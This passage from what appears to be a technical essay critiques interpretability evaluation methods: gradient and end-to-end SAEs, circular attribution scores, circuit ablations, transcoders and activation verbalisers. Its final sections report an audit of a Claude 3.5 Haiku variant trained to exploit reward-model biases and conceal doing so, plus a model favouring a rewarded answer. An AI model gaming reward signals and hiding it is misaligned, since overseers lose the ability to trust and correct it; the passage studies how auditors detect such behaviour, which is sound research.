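$$d_r = \frac{2 d_0 + e_r}{\sqrt{5}}$$

In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $d_0$, so two runs have a cosine similarity of about $4/5$. This matches Song and colleagues' 0.80, even though the runs here share only the prior. More runs would give the same number.

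Song and colleagues got their agreement without such a pull, and they note that methods which force runs to agree treat the symptom instead of the cause. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) also improves stability through small changes to the architecture and training, and its SAE has a lower reconstruction error than the standard TopK version. The lower error makes the stability less likely to come from a constraint that ignores the data.

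Researchers who train SAEs with a borrowed prior should vary the prior between runs, as well as the random starting weights. They can train some SAEs with the measured graph, some with a shuffled graph and some with no graph. If a latent appears in all three groups, the measured graph isn't responsible for it. If it appears only with the measured graph, it may be a real feature that the other SAEs missed or an artifact of the graph, and finding it again in more runs with that graph wouldn't show which.

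## Borrowing gradients and outputs

Training an ordinary SAE penalizes all reconstruction errors of the same length equally, but some of these errors affect the target model more than others. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random changes to language models' activations and found that the effect on the models' loss could vary by three orders of magnitude with the direction of the change. An SAE with a limited dictionary may therefore use latents for large patterns that later layers don't use and miss small ones that affect the answer.

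A builder can correct for this by training the SAE with gradients or outputs from the model's later computation. This is reasonable because a latent that never affects the output is unlikely to be something the model uses. But the latents then affect the output partly because they were trained to, and some of the usual scores measure little besides that effect.

### Choosing latents by gradient

Olmo and colleagues' *gradient SAE* (g-SAE) changes only the rule for choosing which $k$ latents stay on. Instead of the latents with the largest values $z$, as in a TopK SAE, it keeps the set

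$$K = \text{TopK}\Big(z + \beta\, z \odot \big|W_{\text{dec}}^\top \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)\big|\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the target model's loss in predicting the next token, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product $W_{\text{dec}}^\top \nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)$ gives the gradient along each latent's direction. Multiplied by $z$, it estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off.

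The team set $\beta$ to $10^5$, a large value that offsets the small gradients, which averaged only about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ along a latent. Suppose one latent has a value of 4 and a gradient of $10^{-5}$, and another has a value of 2 and a gradient of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The first scores $4 + 4 = 8$ and the second $2 + 10 = 12$. If only one can stay on, a g-SAE keeps the second, whereas an ordinary SAE would keep the first because it compares only their values.

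The training loss is still the reconstruction error, but latents that stay off receive no updates, so the dictionary shifts over time towards directions with large gradients.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the g-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE at the same sparsity. With 32 active latents, 34% of its dictionary was dead (never active), compared with 43% for the TopK SAE. It also raised GPT-2's loss slightly less when its reconstructions replaced the real activations. This last score largely measures what the g-SAE was trained for, since its selection rule keeps the latents whose removal should change the loss most.

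A second problem with the loss score is that the gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't yet in GPT-2's input at that position. A g-SAE needs this gradient whenever it runs, so the latents it selects can contain information about that token. Using the gradient for the model's own most likely next token would avoid this.

A steering test is more independent. For each latent, the team found the tokens that its direction favours most when multiplied by GPT-2's output matrix, then added the direction to activations in unrelated texts. On average, those tokens gained more than five times as much probability with g-SAE latents as with TopK latents, and other tokens gained less. A gradient describes tiny changes in texts where the latent is a candidate, while steering makes large changes elsewhere, so the test could easily have failed. The result is good evidence that g-SAE latents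 have more influence on the output. However, the test counts only tokens that a direction favours immediately, so it underrates latents that work through later layers.

Olmo and colleagues also asked whether training had merely produced latents with unnaturally strong effects. The most influential latents had similar effects in both SAEs, and the g-SAE's advantage came from having fewer latents with almost no effect. Three raters who didn't know which SAE each latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. Their ratings didn't depend on gradients, but 32 latents per SAE may be too few to detect a modest difference.

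### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, removed the reconstruction error from the SAE's own layer altogether. Their *end-to-end SAE* puts its reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations and runs the remaining layers. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

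where $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. A second version, which we can call the downstream SAE, adds the reconstruction error at the layers after the SAE's layer $l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \hat{h}^{(k)} - h^{(k)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

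The team compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose own loss is 3.139.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs only 40% as many active latents as the ordinary SAE to preserve GPT-2's predictions equally well. This shows that it compresses better, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses these latents, because the comparison scores both SAEs on how well they preserve the output, and only the end-to-end SAE was trained to preserve it. The comparison measures the increase in loss rather than the KL divergence used in training, but an SAE that leaves the output distribution unchanged makes both zero.

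Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to choose the loss, but it doesn't make a low loss evidence for anything beyond how much performance the explanation accounts for.

The end-to-end SAE did worse than the ordinary SAE on two measures outside its loss. Its reconstructions led to much larger errors at every later layer, which suggests that the model reached nearly the same output through different intermediate computations. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random weights also learned quite different latents, whereas ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. The downstream SAE corrected both faults. Its low error at later layers was expected, since its loss includes that error. The agreement between its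 training runs is better evidence that the extra loss term helped, though a shared constraint can also make runs agree.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested single latents from the same three kinds of SAE. They chose latents that were not active in a text, added their directions to GPT-2's activations and measured the KL divergence of the output. In SAEs with about 30 active latents per token, the end-to-end latents had the smallest effect of the three. Downstream latents also had less effect than ordinary ones when the changes were small, but the gap narrowed as the changes grew.

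This test was not circular, even though it used KL divergence, which the end-to-end loss minimises. Training compares whole reconstructions with the original and does not require each direction to have a large effect alone. The result counts against the claim that end-to-end latents are individually more important, but it is not decisive, because the test switches latents on where they would normally be off, and Lee and Heimersheim note that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair to end-to-end ones.

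Later work also showed that small changes to an SAE can improve its output score. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on ordinary reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels. In a related experiment, adding rank-2 matrices to a finished SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from fine-tuning all the weights. Such a simple correction is unlikely to have given thousands of latents better meanings.

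SAEs trained end to end from the start also scored lower on several benchmarks, despite a similar effect on the model's loss. One benchmark tests whether changing latents can alter where the model says a city is without altering which language it says is spoken there. Karvonen suspects the lower scores are partly because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts. He also says these SAEs may be more faithful to the model, whose real representations may be less tidy than the benchmarks reward.

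### Explanations that contain the answer

An attribution method can also be trained on a model's outputs. A *selector* network picks a few pixels or words from an input, and a *predictor* network tries to produce the right label from those alone. When the aim is to explain a target model, the right label is that model's own prediction. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features seem to be the ones that matter.

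Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how this can fail when the two networks train together. They applied an existing method, L2X, to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and let the selector pick one pixel from each. The predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, although nobody could recognise a digit from one pixel.

The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and encode the result in its choice of pixel. For example, it might pick the first pixel for every 0 and the second for every 1. Ten of the 784 pixel positions are enough, and the predictor can ignore the chosen pixel's brightness. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature.

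Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value makes a heart scan useful for predicting whether a patient will die, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin value to pick the scan and then leave troponin out, because the choice of scan already reveals to the predictor whether the value was normal. In synthetic data with such a switch, three jointly trained methods selected the switching variable in only 24% to 62% of cases.

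Their remedy is to train an evaluator, EVAL-X, separately on random selections:

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q_\eta(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

Here $r$ keeps each pixel with probability one half, $m(x, r)$ hides the others, and $q_\eta$ is the evaluator's probability for the label. The positions of the visible pixels are unrelated to the digit, so the evaluator can't learn a code based on them. When given the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing among ten digits. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's choices would not have helped, because it could learn the code from them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats this objection.

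Jethani and colleagues also built a new explainer, REAL-X, whose selector trains against a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X. On the digits, its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X, but this score measures what REAL-X was trained to improve. A comparison on 50 chest X-rays provides better evidence. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected areas were sufficient for a diagnosis, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method.

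EVAL-X also has a weakness with very short explanations. Random selection keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so the evaluator is trained on essentially no inputs with only a handful of pixels. A low score for a 20-pixel explanation could partly reflect this gap in training, though the gap doesn't justify L2X's single-pixel explanations.

A high EVAL-X score can show that the selected words are evidence for the label, but not that the model relied on them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a classifier's prediction for each film review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The selection used nothing about the classifier except its prediction, yet EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with 10 words per review and 92.4% with 100, almost the classifier's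 own 92.5%.

### Scores that repeat the method's own operation

A method can share an operation with its score even if nothing is trained. Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the formula

$$R_i = f(x) - f\big(x \odot (1 - m_i)\big)$$

where $m_i$ marks the part to hide. A common score for explanations, *comprehensiveness*, is the model's confidence in its prediction minus its confidence after deletion of the explanation. If the explanation is a single word, and hiding means deleting, the two formulas are the same. Picking the word with the largest $R_i$ then gives the highest possible comprehensiveness for any model whatsoever.

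The score still correctly describes what deletion does. But it adds no support for the claim that the model relied on that word when reading the intact text, because a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined the same issue in a test that masks an image's pixels in order of importance. Both the lost information and the strangeness of the masked images helped lower the output.

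Hsia and colleagues showed that a classifier's behaviour on damaged inputs can be changed greatly without affecting its behaviour on real ones. They put a wrapper around a film review classifier that detects whether it has received a whole review, only the explanation, or the review without the explanation. It passes whole reviews to the original classifier and sets the confidence in the other two cases to whatever gives the best score. For explanations based on attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best of the real methods, scored 0.38 without it.

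Nobody would use such a wrapper to explain a model honestly, but it proves that comprehensiveness depends on more than how a model handles real reviews. Two models can behave identically on those reviews and get very different scores.

### Circuits and their ablations

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out some task. Researchers usually test one by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. Many search algorithms also use ablation to find circuits, keeping the connections that do the most damage when ablated.

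*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The score is the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The original study reported 87%. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, even though the circuit was defined in terms of connections. Ablating at all token positions, instead of only those outside the circuit's stated positions, lowered the score.

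Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The original study divided the averages. Averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit too.

A small transformer compiled from a known program shows how the choice of ablation can change the result. The program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses its connection to the input only to get each character's position. *Zero ablation* sets the signal on a connection to zero, which removes the position information, so the connection appears essential. *Resample ablation* replaces the signal with one from another text. This leaves the position information unchanged,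 so the connection appears unnecessary.

Earlier researchers had searched for circuits by resampling but compared the results with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and no algorithm fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues used a reference based on resampling and adapted two of the three algorithms to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. This agreement is informative because the program is known and the searches could have failed. But it only supports a claim about connections carrying information that differs between texts. A full account of what the model needs would also have to include the position signal.

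### One task, 7,561 circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much such choices affect the conclusions. Mahale varied seven choices on the same GPT-2 task, including the search objective, the ablation and the scoring metric, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold for its own metric. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model where most of the circuit lay and how widely the circuit was spread.

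Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from many components in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it comes from a few components in late layers. Each of these circuits had passed its own test, so a reader cannot use a pass to determine which statement is right.

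The tests also differed greatly in strictness. The threshold rejected 13 of 3,960 combinations with comprehensiveness and 3,083 with *sufficiency*, which measures how well the circuit works alone. The comprehensiveness test comes close to Rubinov's definition of a circular analysis, a test that almost always accepts the model.

Using a single metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only whether they lay in early, middle or late layers, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore find something real about the model, but less than a single confident statement would suggest.

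One explanation is that all these circuits are different parts of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence for this on another task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

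Mahale argues that his circuits are not interchangeable in this way. He compared which examples each circuit got right and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means that two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies. But about a third of his circuits had only ten connections, and the accuracy of the smallest was close to 50%. Circuits that barely perform the task would show only chance agreement even if they were fragments of the same mechanism. The two studies also varied different things, since Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs.

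The way circuits are scored and compared can hide these differences. Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, so the higher score depended on connections outside the circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two models' circuits shared many attention heads when a fixed rule resolved ties between equally scored heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply, so much of the apparent agreement came from the shared rule.

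### Which score to withhold

A builder who trains on gradients or outputs should decide beforehand which score to keep out of the whole process, including tuning. For example, if the builder chooses $\beta$ in a g-SAE by its effect on the model's loss, that effect can no longer serve as an independent test, even though the loss never appears in the training objective.

| What shaped the explainer | Score that repeats it | Score to withhold |
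|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the model's loss | Increase in loss; gradient along each latent | Effect of adding or removing single latents in new texts |
| The output distribution | KL divergence or increase in loss with the SAE in place | Effect of single latents; error at later layers; agreement between runs |
| Predictions, through a jointly trained predictor | That predictor's accuracy | Accuracy of an evaluator trained separately on random selections |
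| Deletion of parts of the input | Fall in the output after deletion | Effect of replacing those parts with plausible alternatives |
| One kind of ablation in a circuit search | Performance under the same ablation | Performance on other kinds of input, with only the circuit's own connections kept |

Withholding a score from training may leave the explainer worse than it could have been. The downstream SAE is probably better than the plain end-to-end one because Braun and colleagues included the error at later layers in the loss. But that error can then no longer be used to tell whether the SAE takes a different route through the model, so the effect of single latents becomes the more useful test.

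Switching to another ablation to test a circuit independently can change the claim being tested. A circuit found by resampling may fail under zero ablation only because it leaves out signals that are the same in every text. Testing it on new kinds of input with the original ablation keeps the claim the same, so a failure is easier to interpret.

The right score to withhold also depends on what the latents are for. Researchers who want to steer the model can reasonably train latents on their influence and then test them on behaviour that can't be measured from a single token, such as whether the model stays on a topic for a whole paragraph. Finding out which concepts the model represents requires a score that doesn't reward influence at all, such as blind human ratings of what each latent responds to.

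## Explainers that copy parts of the model

Some explainers contain parts of the target model, unlike an SAE trained on gradients or outputs, which learns its own weights. Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools use the target's own attention, and many language models that describe activations start as copies of the target. A copied part automatically matches the target, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

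### Replacement models

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored *transcoders*, which imitate an MLP with a wider layer where only a few latents are active at a time. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, instead of reconstructing its own input as an SAE does, so its latents describe a step of computation.

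Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the latents and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

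The team replaces the real MLP outputs with these predictions to get a *replacement model*. To study a single prompt, they build a *local replacement model*, which also copies values from the target model's run on that prompt.

| Part of the target | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Predicted by the transcoder | Predicted, plus a copied error term |
| Attention weights | Computed afresh by the target's attention layers | Fixed at their values from the original run |
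| Normalisation factors, which rescale activations | Computed afresh | Fixed at their values from the original run |

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the direct effect of one latent on a later one linear. The input to any latent is then an exact sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error terms. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows leading to the output.

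The local replacement model always gives the same output as the target because its error term is $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, so each layer passes on $\hat{y}^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell) = y^\ell$. If the true value is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2. If it predicts −40, the error term is 45. The next layer receives 5 in both cases, and a transcoder that always predicted zero would match the target just as well. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes this correction as preserving the original MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

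### Checks that could have failed

The replacement model without error terms can fail, because mistakes in early layers feed into later ones. When the target was an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the target's on 50% of test prompts. The team left out the easiest tokens, which the target predicted with at least 80% confidence.

Error terms also show how much a graph leaves unexplained. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and 39% to error terms. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, 37% traced back to the tokens. A more lenient score, the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors, was about 0.8 for both graphs. The two scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. For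 example, if each of two steps is 80% explained, the whole path is only 64% explained.

Perturbations test whether the target responds as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The last-digit and size pathways seem partly separate, but the graph doesn't predict every answer.

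Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. The team also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the target model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more trustworthy over short distances.

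Even these tests share some of the copied structure. The team kept attention fixed in the target model during the perturbations, so the tests couldn't detect effects that normally work by changing attention. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a perturbation is almost certain to confirm a direct arrow, because the arrow's weight comes from the same linear path that carries the perturbation. If a graph shows latent A exciting B and B exciting C, the effect of A on C is the informative result.

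Cross-layer transcoders also affect how many steps an explanation has. In graphs for a question about national capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but a short path is weak evidence that the model takes few steps. In a later toy experiment with a known Boolean circuit, cross-layer transcoders rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties could favour that sum over the original steps.

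### What frozen attention leaves out

Suppose the model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to latents that mark the letter B, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three latents by hand that respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these latents mattered to the answer. The team writes that frozen attention makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

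A missing arrow is therefore not evidence that a word is unimportant. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, but any replication that uses the same frozen attention cannot provide that evidence either.

Explaining attention means explaining the products of queries and keys. If the vector at position $t$ is approximately a sum of latent directions $\sum_i a_i d_i$, and the vector at $t'$ is $\sum_j b_j d_j$, then

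$$q_t \cdot k_{t'} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

Each term is how much one pair of latents raises or lowers the attention score. With 100 active latents at each position, there are 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, so each head has about 50 million terms. Ameisen and colleagues consider this decomposition natural but worry about its size. They also suspect that several heads often share one function, in which case the terms for a single head could be misleading.

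A follow-up project, still an early attempt, trained transcoders in which each latent depends on only a small, learned set of earlier latents. It also added SAEs for attention outputs, which describe what the heads write but not why they attend where they do. The attention weights still came from the original model, which the author calls a deficiency. The sparse version adds no error terms back, so its reconstructions could fail, and on the six-layer model Pythia-70M, errors did build up from layer to layer. Many latents also died in training.

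### Does a model explain itself best?

An explainer can also start from a copy of the model's weights, as do many verbalisers, which are language models that describe activations in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the *privileged access hypothesis*, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list this hypothesis among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

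The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. The team took latent directions from its SAEs, inserted each into an explainer in place of a word's vector, and trained the explainer to produce an existing description of the latent. In one test, a judge model compared the explainer's descriptions of new latents with reference descriptions. A harder test used whole activation vectors, a type of input not used in training, and measured how well each description predicted where in a text the vector's direction was active. Both tests have a maximum score of 100.

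| Explainer | New latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target beats Qwen and the much larger 70B Llama, but its own predecessor does just as well. Qwen and the 70B Llama represent text with different vectors, so they receive the target's vectors through a linear map. When the team fitted this map to the 70B Llama's activations before training, most of the gap on new latents disappeared. On whole activations, looking up the most similar training latent beat both models, which suggests that they had difficulty decoding the vectors. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having similar activations.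 *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one shared decoder for several target models, likewise treats same-model explanation as the easier setting because it requires no alignment.

An explainer that fits the model well also needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training latents, the same-model explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

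In another of the team's experiments, the explainer received only text, so similar activations can't explain the result. The target, now Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. But the copy may be able to find the target's no-hint answer by answering the question itself, so its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean it can report how the target computed its answer.

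*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage in ordinary written explanations. It replaced each model's explanation with one from a model from another family that had given the same answer, then measured how much each explanation helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour. Models' own explanations helped more in every family. Matching the answers is a useful control because otherwise an explanation could help just by revealing the answer.

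Other self-reports are much less reliable, even though the model giving them has the same weights as the model it describes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and asked them to rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. After they used a tool that claimed to reset their processing state but did nothing to the task, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. A neutral tool had smaller effects. The ratings might track a real internal state that the wording changed, but they are poor evidence about progress on the task.

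### Whose knowledge is in the description?

When a verbaliser names the right fact, it may have read the fact from the activation, or it may have recovered the input text from the activation and supplied the fact from its own memory. As an earlier section reported, verbalisers did no better on common benchmarks than a model given only the input text. That comparison doesn't show whether the activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer from memory.

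Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, without any activations. The ordinary Llama averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question, the same as the verbaliser that received the activations directly. The verbaliser's score is therefore no evidence that it read anything from the activations besides the input text.

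The team also trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes matched the stereotypes of their name, and a verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes and trained a new target on them, accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from this new target, verbalisers gave the original, stereotypical answers more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

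A further version used made-up names even for the attributes, so a verbaliser couldn't guess them from a name. The table averages the published results over six attributes. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser on questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation without this training.

| Models that had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
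| Target and verbaliser | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last two rows are the most damaging, because a verbaliser that had learned the facts scored at least as well when the target had not learned them. Each question in those rows had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of the scores. Patchscopes also counts an answer as correct if it appears in any of several attempts. But neither point explains why removing the knowledge from the target did not lower the scores.

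The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The verbalisers may have failed to read facts that were in the activations, or the facts may barely have been there. The second explanation is plausible because a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 in the version with at most ten answers. A better test would first use a probe to confirm that the activation contains the fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also suggest using inputs on which the two models disagree, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbaliser's answer.

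### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for reference descriptions. Their verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

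where AR is the reconstructor. Both models start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Plain copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning on the loss raised it to between 60% and 80%.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Verbalisers made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. The descriptions did improve on tests of whether they revealed known properties of the input, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. They avoid this problem by using the tests to compare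 stages of training, since the verbaliser's starting knowledge is the same throughout.

The descriptions that these systems start training with may affect their final descriptions more than the loss does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started some systems from plausible descriptions and others from implausible ones, which it doesn't call "false" because even an odd description might fit the underlying computation. During training, the share of plausible descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and rose from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second. If reconstruction determined what the descriptions mean, the two groups should have ended up closer together. The experiments were small, so the results may not apply to Anthropic's systems.

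Interventions provide better evidence, but copying makes their results harder to interpret too. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. Odd answers became much more common. The reconstructor therefore turns words into directions that affect the target. But because it started as a copy of the target's own early layers, it might produce a useful direction from any text about rewards and penalties, even if the verbaliser's description had been wrong. Making the same edit in a description written without access to the activation would test this.

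Independent methods can confirm a description more directly. When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. An attribution graph supported this and showed the model attending more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

The hardest case to interpret is an audit of a Claude 3.5 Haiku variant. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's training text contained none of these documents, yet the descriptions it produced mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the fictional study. An automated auditor using the autoencoder could find the cause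 of the behaviour without access to the training data, while an SAE trained on generic text didn't reliably help.

However, the verbaliser started from the variant's own weights, which had already been trained on the documents, an advantage the SAE lacked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as drawing out knowledge that the model already had. That is a success for an auditor, who wants to find the hidden cause by any method, but it is weaker evidence that a particular activation represented the biases at a particular moment. The activation probably played some part, since autoencoders trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

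A more informative design would start the verbaliser from ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was never trained on the invented documents. Llama-3-8B explained its successor's activations as well as the successor did, so starting from a close relative may preserve most of the benefit of copying. If this verbaliser still described the hidden biases, the information would almost certainly have come from the activations. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because a verbaliser can miss facts it never learned even when the activations contain them.

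## Probes and searches trained on labels from the model

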